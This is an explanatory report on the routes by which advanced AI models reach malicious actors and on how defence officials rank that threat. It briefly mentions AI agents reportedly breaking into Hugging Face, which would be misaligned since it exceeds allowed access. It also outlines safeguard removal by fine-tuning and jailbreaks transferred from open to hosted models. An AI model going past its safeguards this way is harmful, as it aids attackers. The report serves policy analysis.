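# Defence Officials and the Spread of Advanced AI Models to Malicious Actors

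## How an advanced AI model can reach malicious actors

AI proliferation is the spread of AI capabilities to people and organisations that did not have them before. Most of it is ordinary commerce, but defence and national security officials worry about the spread to rival states, criminals, armed groups and lone individuals who would use an advanced model to break into networks, build weapons or deceive the public. How a model reaches such people, and whether anyone can take it back, depends largely on who holds the very large computer file that contains its weights.

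The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) began a project on the spread of AI to malicious actors in August 2025. Diplomats had already been raising the danger for years. States included it in the principles on lethal autonomous weapons that they adopted in 2019, and the General Assembly referred to it in a December 2024 resolution. But much of the discussion had come to focus on one scenario, in which an armed group acquires an autonomous weapon. The project's announcement, *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (UNIDIR, 2025), outlined a plan to map all the main pathways, with two case studies: commercial drones refitted for combat and language models adapted for malicious use. The two need separate treatment because computing power, data, talent and cost matter to different degrees in each. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*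 (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors and why policy has not kept pace.

### Weights, and who holds them

Developers build a language model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the text well. The research institute RAND (2024) studied how to protect the weights, rather than the training data or code, because they are the product of all the expensive work that goes into a model. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken. Running a finished model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, the $78 million spent training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

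Someone who obtains the file of a model's weights avoids the expense of training it. According to RAND, they then need only its architecture, meaning the layout the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. A skilled person might work out the architecture from the weights. Computing power is a real limit for the largest models, which take up terabytes and run on racks of data-centre chips. But cloud companies rent such chips by the hour, and many smaller models run on a laptop.

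With a hosted model, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a licensed provider. A user sends a request through an app or an application programming interface (API, a channel for other software) and gets only the answer back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. In *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, places both on a spectrum. Fully open-source models are at the far end because their developers also release components that usually stay private, such as the training code and data. The institute cites a report by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, which put open models at about 33 percent of usage by late 2025.

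After release, the developer of a hosted model can log what users ask, refuse requests, ban accounts, fix a weakness for all users at once and, as a last resort, switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model keeps almost none of this control. It can publish a safer version or attach a licence, but nobody has to install the new version and criminals will ignore the licence. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, reviewed open-weight models in July 2024. *Public Safety*, the part of its report that covers misuse, concludes that nobody can feasibly reverse a release of weights. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report adds that malicious actors can use open-weight models entirely offline, where no provider sees them.

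Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor and ban users much as a developer can. But a banned user can switch to another host or download the model.

### Why safeguards come off

Some safeguards are separate filters that read the request or the answer and block it. A person who runs the model at home can leave them out. Other safeguards are trained into the model. The developer trains it on harmful requests paired with refusals until it usually refuses. That tendency is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, so further training (fine-tuning) can overwrite it. Refusal training mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so the model then answers harmful requests. NTIA cites a 2023 experiment in which Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while preserving its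 performance.

Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release. NTIA thought this might work, but noted in 2024 that technical understanding of how well different safeguards hold was still limited. Other people can also put back what a developer leaves out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave NTIA the example of Evo, an open model trained on genetic sequences. Less than a month after its release, users had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Gene therapists use these viruses, so this was not an attack, but it shows that someone with suitable data can add a capability the developer chose to withhold.

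### Four routes

Publishing a model's weights makes it available to more people than any other route. Anyone, from a foreign defence ministry to a teenager, can then use the model if they have the computing power to run it and enough skill to install it. Altering the model takes more skill, though far less than training one. Copies multiply fast. The American Action Forum reports more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Nearly all are presumably harmless, but they show that deleting the original download page would achieve little.

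Malicious actors can also steal the model file from its developer. RAND listed 38 methods in nine categories, ranging from stolen passwords and bribed employees to armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Others need the resources of a state. The experts RAND consulted judged eight of the 38 likely out of reach for criminal groups and insiders but feasible for leading intelligence services. The file's size helps the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than the transfer of a document, but a leak cannot be undone. RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked, and cited press reports on models from Meta (2023) and the French company Mistral (2024).

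A theft gives the model to one new holder, who may have every reason to keep it secret. A spy service, for example, gains little by sharing a stolen frontier model. But in the leaks, the file went onto the open internet, where anyone could download it.

Thieves can also target the methods used to develop a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study, found that these are harder to guard than model weights, because a training trick can leak in a conversation at a party. They are also harder to use. Stolen weights provide a working model at once, while a stolen training recipe is useful only to an actor with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, which in practice means a state or a sizeable company. Cheap techniques for improving a finished model are an exception. The study identifies a risk that small teams or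 even individuals could use them to strengthen a model that is already public.

In distillation, a developer sends a hosted model large numbers of requests and trains its own model on the answers, which gives the new model similar abilities without anyone taking the original's file. Distillation requires a model to start from, computing power, competent engineers and many accounts, so it suits companies and states more than gangs. RAND's experts agreed in 2024 that its feasibility was very uncertain. By March 2026, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, was accusing Chinese firms of distilling its models through mass account networks, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). A provider that detects the copying can close the accounts to stop it, but cannot recover what the new model has already learned. If the copier then publishes the new model's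 weights, anyone can get them.

Misusing a hosted account requires less than any other route. A malicious actor needs only a subscription, perhaps under a false name, and wording that gets past the safeguards (a "jailbreak"), because the developer supplies the computing power. The developer also keeps the most control on this route. It can spot the abuse, cut off the user and repair the gap, but it cannot take back answers already given. Restricting who may have an account helps only if outsiders cannot get around the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported that a handful of people in a private chat group had gained access to a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release, apparently by guessing where it was located online.

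Open models can also help attackers get past the safeguards on hosted ones. Attackers can experiment on a downloaded model unobserved for as long as they like, then try the resulting attacks on hosted models. NTIA mentions a jailbreak that researchers developed on Llama 2, which also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

### The actors, and the officials who watch them

The term "malicious actor" covers people who have little in common. RAND classified attacks by the people, time and money behind a single operation to compare how capable these actors are of stealing a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same scale.

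| Level | A single operation is comparable to | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies; also insiders |
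| 4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The scale measures an actor's ability to steal but not what the actor wants. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a paper on AI and weapons of mass destruction, Bajema and Zarka stress that capability and intent are separate.

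Rival states have the most capability. They want intelligence and military advantage, they can use all four routes, and the strongest can train their own models. Criminals mostly want money, so they look for cheap tools that work at volume. The two groups overlap in cyberattacks, where the Paris Peace Forum (2026) reports both criminal and state-affiliated actors trying to use hosted and open-weight models. Armed groups seek political effect through violence, and their means vary widely. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible concern, though this doesn't mean one has happened. Individuals have the fewest resources and the least predictable aims, but some harms require almost no resources. The International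 AI Safety Report, as quoted by ASIS International, found that people with no technical skill can make harmful fake images, video and audio anonymously, often with tools that cost little or nothing.

*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identifies three differences between AI and other civilian goods used in wars, such as the Toyota pick-up trucks used by the terrorist organisation ISIS. AI lowers the skill and manpower that some sophisticated attacks require, lets the same people operate on a larger scale, and might create new ways of doing harm. The lower skill threshold matters most to those who had little skill to begin with. Criminals, armed groups and individuals could seldom steal a frontier model and could not train one, so concerns about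 them focus largely on models being published. States also gain from publication, and Boulanin and colleagues warn that the open release of highly capable models could affect how countries compete in military AI. However, a state that loses access to open models still has other ways to obtain advanced AI, which a lone attacker may lack.

"Defence officials" here means the staff of defence ministries, serving military officers, intelligence officials, and the diplomats and civil servants who deal with arms control. The term excludes company employees, civilian agencies such as NTIA, and researchers at RAND, SIPRI or UNIDIR, though officials read their work and sometimes contribute to it. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed about the theft of model weights, six were government national security personnel and fourteen worked for frontier AI companies.

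### The comparison with nuclear material

Officials who deal with proliferation learned much of their trade on nuclear weapons, and comparing AI with those weapons is useful mainly for showing the differences. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and costly plants can make. Selling that material reduces the seller's stock, and inspectors can weigh it, seal it and check it against the books. Once a model's weights are out, copying them costs next to nothing and leaves the original in place. A copy fits on a few disks, which inspectors could not hope to find. For this reason, RAND remarks that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Training a model still requires scarce advanced chips, data centres and engineers, and inspectors can count the chips and buildings. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have likened the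 destabilising power of highly capable AI to that of nuclear weapons, a claim that Boulanin and colleagues describe as highly debated. The second phase of UNIDIR's project, planned for 2026, was to examine how far export controls and other non-proliferation tools can adapt to AI.

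## How highly defence officials rank the threat, and why

Defence and security officials who rank the dangers of AI tend to put hostile use at or near the top. The hostile users they have in mind range from the Chinese military to local gangs. The evidence comes from one survey of American practitioners, two rounds of consultations among states, and a few speeches and official documents. None of it covers the publication of model weights as a separate threat.

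### The survey of US practitioners

The most detailed figures come from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, as saying that the group included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council.

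IST asked defence officials to rank the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Seventy-two percent put adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons, in their top three, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Security holes in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied at 39 percent. The two leading answers both concern deliberate misuse, since hostile actors also use AI to spread disinformation.

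These percentages count a first place and a third place alike, so for ranking questions IST also used a score that weights them differently. A respondent's first choice gets three points, the second two, the third one and every other option zero, and an option's score is its average over all respondents. A threat that half the respondents put first, and the rest leave out of their top three, scores 1.5, but it scores only 0.5 if that half put it third. Misuse, in the top three of 72 percent of respondents, could score anything from 0.72 to 2.16, and disinformation, in the top three of 51 percent, anything from 0.51 to 1.53. These ranges overlap, so the percentages don't quite prove that misuse would also have the higher score. Disinformation would score higher only if the people who chose it gave it, on average, over 1.4 times as many points as the people who chose misuse gave to misuse.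 For example, if everyone who chose disinformation had put it first and everyone who chose misuse had put it second, disinformation would have scored 1.53 and misuse 1.44.

About 45 of the 111 people in the sample, or two in five, had worked in the Defense Department, though some have since left. They made up 47 percent of the roughly 97 people (87 percent of the sample) with government service. Diplomats who negotiate arms control and intelligence officers are also relevant, and 36 percent of those with government service had worked in the State Department and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. These groups overlap because many people had worked in several places. IST published no separate results for people with Defense Department experience, so its figures describe the wider US security establishment, in which they were the largest group.

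The survey is an imperfect measure of defence officials' views. IST used a convenience sample, recruiting through its professional networks and asking participants to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and paid $150 for a completed survey. People already worried about AI were probably more likely to be invited and to accept, and 93 percent of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. All participants were based in the United States and saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. The survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely.

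The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili pointed out that the survey opened just after Anthropic had presented Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and closed just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. Respondents therefore had an example of what a hostile user might do with a model, but not yet the most prominent example of models causing trouble on their own.

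The bigger difficulty for anyone interested in proliferation is that the category "adversarial misuse" covers the Chinese military, a ransomware gang, a terrorist cell and a lone extremist. An officer who worries about China's own models would choose the same answer as one who worries about what a teenager can download, although keeping American weights private would do much less about the first problem than the second. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss the 72 percent mainly in terms of rival states. They cite the erosion of US technological superiority, the risk of escalation with China (which 54 percent expected AI to increase), and a reported deal in which Russia traded combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. None of their 58 findings concerns whether developers should publish weights. The survey is decent evidence that American security practitioners who follow AI worry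 more about hostile use than about the other threats on the list, but weak evidence of what they think about open models.

### Cyber, chemical and biological weapons

Forty-two people, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered the survey's optional questions on cyberattacks. They ranked the main challenges from AI-driven threats, and their top three included attacks that come faster than defenders can respond (70 percent of respondents), a lower barrier to entry for less-skilled attackers (68 percent), and the volume of attacks (57 percent). The lower barrier is directly a concern about proliferation, since major intelligence services already have the skills.

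When asked about particular uses of AI, 52 percent of the group called finding software flaws and turning them into weapons a critical risk, and 90 percent called it critical or high. Only 23 percent said the same of wholly new attack techniques. Their written comments help explain the difference. One respondent did not expect AI to break security, but thought it would be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps endemic to most organizations". Others pointed to water utilities, rural power companies and town governments, which have many such gaps and few people to close them. They seem to have had in mind an ordinary criminal working through a long list of neglected systems.

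Of these respondents, 81 percent said AI was very likely to improve every defensive capability on IST's list, but 57 percent expected the balance to shift towards attackers. Both can be true if well-funded organisations get the better defences and everybody gets the attacks, as several respondents predicted in their comments.

Only 25 people answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons, so one person's answer shifts a result by four percentage points. Thirteen thought AI favoured attackers, six saw a rough balance, three thought it favoured defenders and three were unsure. The group worried more about biology than chemistry. Sixty-four percent were very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen the problem of biological research that can serve both medicine and weapons, compared with 41 percent for chemical research with similar dual uses.

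A third of those who answered said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons, and another 37 percent expected it to do so within two or three years. At the launch event, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that 70 percent had answered "already", but that figure combines the two groups. Hopkins was surprised by how much the respondents agreed, having seen much less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory. Security specialists may have a better sense of what adversaries want to do, but they may also underestimate how hard the laboratory work is.

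Some respondents shared that second suspicion. One called custom pathogen design "neat and exciting and scary" but far less important than being able to grow a pathogen, store it and spread it effectively. Respondents also disagreed about who posed the main threat. Some named small non-state actors, while others named state programmes large enough to produce a weapon. The two disagreements are connected, because a capable model could matter most to a small group if expertise is what attackers lack. If production is the obstacle, a better design tool mainly helps those who already have laboratories and staff, mostly states.

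### What other governments fear

Outside the United States, officials more often have armed groups in mind. In 2025, Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened states for five regional meetings on military AI, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. The meetings prepared for the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute UNIDIR, attended all five. She writes in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that participants across the regions named the spread of AI to non-state armed groups as a major concern, along with organised criminals, gangs and insurgents acquiring it.

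They said such groups were already using AI for logistics, financing, combat support and disinformation, and to harm national agencies. They feared this would undermine state authority and disrupt military operations. The concern was most prominent among African states. Several states in West Asia and the Middle East were more concerned about how AI might affect nuclear stability.

This order of priorities makes sense given the wars these governments face. An earlier report, *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024), cited an estimate of more than 30 armed conflicts in Africa that were not wars between states. At the 2025 meetings, a number of participants from several regions said that such conflicts endangered their security more than wars between states did. When they hear "malicious actor", a Pentagon planner may think first of Beijing, but a defence official in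 the Sahel has good reason to think of the insurgents a few hundred kilometres away.

The earlier report covered a first round of consultations, held in 2024 in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online. Armed groups came up at every meeting in that round too, but the emphasis on their acquiring AI was most distinctive in Latin America and the Caribbean, where states tied it to organised crime. In Asia, some states gave priority to misuse by "malicious" actors and others to the humanitarian effects of military AI. The two reports show that the concern is widespread, but not how many states hold it or whether it has grown or spread from one region to the rest. Afina summarises the discussions without giving counts, and different people may have come to the two rounds of meetings.

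"AI" also meant many things in these discussions. Participants in 2024 gave two examples of misuse: hired hacktivists using generative AI to write or improve malware, and people refitting uncrewed vehicles. Only the malware example involves the kind of model whose weights a developer might publish. But states did list free open-source AI, along with cheap commercial products, among the reasons the technology is so accessible.

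The officials didn't all conclude that access should be reduced. Participants in the 2024 discussions warned that measures against proliferation must not unfairly disadvantage states with few resources, which stand to gain a lot from cheap AI. In Latin America, some of these states already use AI in cyber defence because they lack the staff to keep up with attacks by armed groups and criminal organisations. At round tables that UNIDIR held in 2025, mainly for companies, academics and civil society, participants worried about armed groups obtaining AI-enhanced hacking tools but also wanted to preserve the benefits of open-source AI for the Global South.

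Governments addressed part of the concern in the Blueprint for Action from the September 2024 summit, reproduced in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*. They stressed the need to prevent AI from helping states or non-state actors, including terrorist groups, to acquire weapons of mass destruction. China and Russia did not endorse the Blueprint. Kenya's defence minister, Soipan Tuya, has promised to implement it and has backed work on a UN resolution, ADF Magazine reports. But Tuya praised the document for its transparency, accountability and inclusivity, so endorsing it does not necessarily mean that a government ranks proliferation first.

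### An expert ranking from Australia

An Australian study separates some of the threats that IST combined. The organisation Good Ancestors asked 64 experts in AI and public policy to assess five threats using the method of the United Kingdom's national risk assessment. The study was addressed to officials but was not a poll of them. The results appear in *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist, on the site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

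The experts gave top priority to AI that makes dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattacks or CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), available to more people. They estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that this would cause at least "moderate" harm within five years. That threshold is low, at more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs, and a single bad cyberattack could exceed it. If the threat materialised, the experts expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in economic damage a year in Australia alone. They estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that developers would lose control of a model and cause harm above the threshold.

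Misuse of open-weight models was a separate category and did not rank first, but the experts could still have considered it important. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and uses it to plan an attack belongs in both categories, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the danger comes from publishing models. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that 86 percent of the experts rated the government's measures against open-weight misuse as inadequate.

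The Australian experts and IST's respondents both rank malicious use above AI that escapes human control. The two results are not fully independent, because both studies drew on people with a professional interest in AI risk, and the Australian study uses its findings to argue for stronger regulation.

### Reasons for the concern

American officials often treat the spread of AI as a loss of advantage. IST asked separately about risks in the military use of AI. "Adversary AI systems degrading US technological superiority" came third by points score, behind AI that speeds up operations beyond what human commanders can control and weapons that kill without human authorisation. The Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, found that China's frontier models were narrowing the gap with American ones. A rival that steals an American model, or downloads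 a published one, closes some of that gap without paying for the training.

A government fighting insurgents could lose a different advantage. Its army has analysts, engineers and surveillance equipment that the insurgents mostly lack. A model that can translate intercepted messages, write malware or plan supplies gives them a little of what a general staff provides, even if it isn't a frontier model. This may be why states with no AI industry worry about proliferation as much as those that have one.

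Officials also doubt that their institutions can respond in time. In IST's survey, 59 percent of respondents named the speed of response as one of the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 48 percent named legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 percent named coordination between government and companies. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Another complained that colleagues believe they have time to act and plan. Several said the government lacks the experts to test new models and so has to trust what companies tell it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who wrote the survey's foreword with Reiner, said the response is slow because reorganisation is treated as optional.

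When defenders are slow to respond, the spread of a capability is more dangerous, even if they receive it on the same day as attackers. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that runs a water plant. A criminal can exploit those flaws that week. The plant's operator has to learn about them, obtain a fix, test it and find a time to shut the system down, which could take months. The more widely the model circulates, the more attackers can exploit the flaws before they are fixed. Some of IST's respondents thought their colleagues had been slow to grasp how quickly new capabilities reach competitors and others.

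At a Washington Post event in June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, expressed concern about the "cyber weapons" that AI companies were releasing and named Mythos as an example. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he wanted companies to be "careful and thoughtful" about models that people could turn into weapons. He suggested that they give the government 30 days to examine such a model, which might reveal weaknesses in systems such as power grids or public hospitals. He said the companies had all agreed this was a good idea.

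Mythos is a hosted model, so the warning was about powerful models in general, not published weights specifically. If officials miss a problem in a hosted model during the 30 days, its developer can still restrict the model later, but with an open-weight model they would have to find every serious problem before release. The government had already labelled Anthropic, which develops Mythos, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and Anthropic had sued. Michael still credited Anthropic, along with OpenAI and Google, with accepting the idea of checks.

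A release of model weights cannot be undone, which matters especially in defence work. In non-proliferation, officials can usually block something, such as a shipment, a payment or the construction of a factory. If they learn too late that a published model can help with an attack, they have nothing comparable to block and can only strengthen defences and pursue the people who misuse it.

Attackers who don't belong to a state are harder to punish, which makes them harder to deter. A government that attacks another can expect retaliation against its forces, territory or economy. A group without territory offers few such targets, and its victim may not know who attacked. State representatives raised a related concern at the 2024 consultation in Istanbul, which covered South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia. They worried about how to hold armed groups liable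 for their use of AI. Afina reports that this would take political will, money and access to the conflict area to collect evidence.

These states were discussing law, but a threat of military punishment meets much the same obstacles, though not everywhere. Many insurgents hold territory that their leaders want to keep, and police can arrest criminals in countries that cooperate. Individuals whom nobody is watching and groups that a friendly government shelters are harder to deter. For them, denying access to a dangerous capability looks more attractive than threatening to punish them afterwards, if denial is possible at all.

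### The Pentagon's preference for speed

The Pentagon's leadership has put a different risk first, that of moving too slowly on AI. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the current name of the Defense Department. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. The memo requires the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It also provides for giving three million military and civilian staff access to leading models, and for a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute.

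The memo describes adversaries as opponents whom American forces must outpace. One project is to find new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities", and another is to use simulations to stay ahead of enemies who have AI. The public text contains nothing about keeping models away from malicious actors, although it has a classified annex. The justification given when Hegseth launched the strategy was that the United States needed military dominance in AI "so no adversary can exploit this technology", as quoted in New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*. On this view, the best protection against hostile AI is to have better AI and field it sooner.

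Hegseth's ranking doesn't strictly contradict the concern about proliferation. In the memo, he weighs the danger that the Pentagon's own systems will misbehave against the danger that they will arrive late. An official can accept that judgement and still want to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, as Michael appears to. In January, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) described Michael as arguing that the department had used too little AI and must now integrate it rapidly. At the June event where he warned of cyber weapons, Michael said with evident satisfaction that monthly government users had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months. Other officials favour open models outright.

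The two aims can still conflict in practice. A military that wants every new model within a month of release has an interest in early releases, and a government check that delays a model's public release may also delay the military's access. Hegseth signed the memo before Anthropic presented Mythos, and Michael spoke afterwards, so some of the difference in emphasis may come from what each had seen.

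IST's respondents were more cautious than the memo. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent wanted equal weight, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. Only 2 percent strongly prioritised speed, while 12 percent strongly prioritised safety. The question was about development in general, not military adoption, and people who agree to a long survey on AI risk may be more careful than their colleagues. Still, 78 percent named cybersecurity and defence among the functions that would benefit most from AI. Like Hegseth, they were bothered by slowness, but they often disagreed with him about how to fix it. Hegseth wanted to remove "blockers" to fielding AI, including testing and certification policies. Several respondents wanted more independent testing, because without it the government has to rely on a company's own claims about what its model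 can do.

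## The case for keeping the most capable models out of circulation

The most restrictive of the main views on preventing misuse of downloadable models is that developers should stop publishing the weights of models above some level of capability, and should guard those weights well enough that nobody can steal them. The best-known versions of this view come from researchers and technology executives, who took the idea of nonproliferation from weapons policy.

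People who hold this view need not oppose most open models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sorts models into tiers and proposes withholding weights only in the top one, because open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, audit it independently and avoid depending on a few companies.

### The argument

1. Some AI capabilities would let a small number of people cause mass harm, for instance by helping them make a virus that starts an epidemic.
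2. Among a very large number of users, a few will want to cause such harm.
3. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them or keep the safeguards in place.
4. So above some level of capability, developers should neither publish weights nor leave them open to theft.

Biology dominates the discussion of mass harm because a virus spreads by itself, so its makers need neither an army nor much money. The same skills in biology, chemistry and programming seem to make a model both valuable and dangerous, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). If so, a developer cannot simply publish a model with the useful skills and leave out the dangerous ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data so that the model never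 learns it. To the extent that this works, a developer could publish a model that is very capable in other ways.

The third premise would matter less if people could be sure of spotting a dangerous model before its release, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that they may notice the danger only after someone has misused the model.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that defenders cannot block the attacks a published model makes possible. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against, and that because terrorists are hard to deter, defenders would have to stop attacks rather than deter them. Supporters of open models dispute the assumption, and if they are right, the case for withholding weights is much weaker.

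### How few people it takes

The size of the risk from the few users who may want to cause mass harm depends on three numbers: how many users there are, what share of them have that intent, and the chance that each of those people succeeds in a given year. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of successful attacks a year. If *k* people have the intent and each succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

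| Users | Share with intent | Chance that each succeeds in a year | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% |

Suppose the first row describes the world without a model and the second the world after its release. Ten people intend to attack in both, and they might have tried anyway, so the model is responsible only for the difference of 0.09 attacks a year. That is still a lot if an attack could kill a million people. Since nobody can withdraw the weights, the risk recurs every year. If the chance of at least one attack is 9.6 percent each year, the chance within a decade is 63 percent, unless defences improve or the people with intent give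 up.

None of the three inputs is well known. Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use an open-weight model. Many people who download a frontier model could not run it at full size, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes misuse of such models as concentrated among well-resourced actors. If that is right, there are far fewer users who matter for misuse than there are downloads, at least until smaller models have the same abilities.

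The share of people who intend to attack is the hardest to estimate, because attacks of this kind have been rare. It may also grow if attacks become easier, since that could tempt people who would never have tried a hard one. The chance of success is easier to measure, and researchers have run trials on parts of it, though with volunteers who have no wish to hurt anyone.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research non-profit, attempted the full calculation for one threat, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. Righetti divided potential attackers into people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a science or engineering degree, and everyone else. Righetti guessed that, among those capable of making a virus, about 0.3 per million of the biologists would try in a typical year, compared with 0.03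 per million of the science and engineering graduates and 0.01 per million of the rest.

Righetti then imagined an AI model that could coach people through laboratory work and attack planning, raising the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Righetti also assumed that the two less expert groups would make attempts twice as often. With no new precautions, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

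Righetti's 90 percent range for the higher risk is wide, from 0.15 to 13 percent. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, reviewed the work and gave a median of 0.6 percent, up from 0.1 percent. They were responding to Righetti's model, so their rough agreement with it is weaker support than independent estimates would be. The sixfold or sevenfold rise is probably more reliable than either risk estimate, because errors in the number of people with intent affect both estimates.

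*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With that same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent if governments required developers to keep the weights of frontier models closed, developers protected the models against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders.

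That is encouraging for people who want to withhold weights, but the 0.4 percent is for all the measures together. Screening DNA orders might account for much of the fall, and it would also work against someone with an open model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters have since slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak, after seeing the results of a laboratory trial.

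### Weights, chips and training secrets

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a plan for nonproliferation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. Superpowers would deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI, an arrangement the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To counter terrorists, the three instead propose limiting access to AI, and they argue that all states have an interest in this, however much those states distrust each other.

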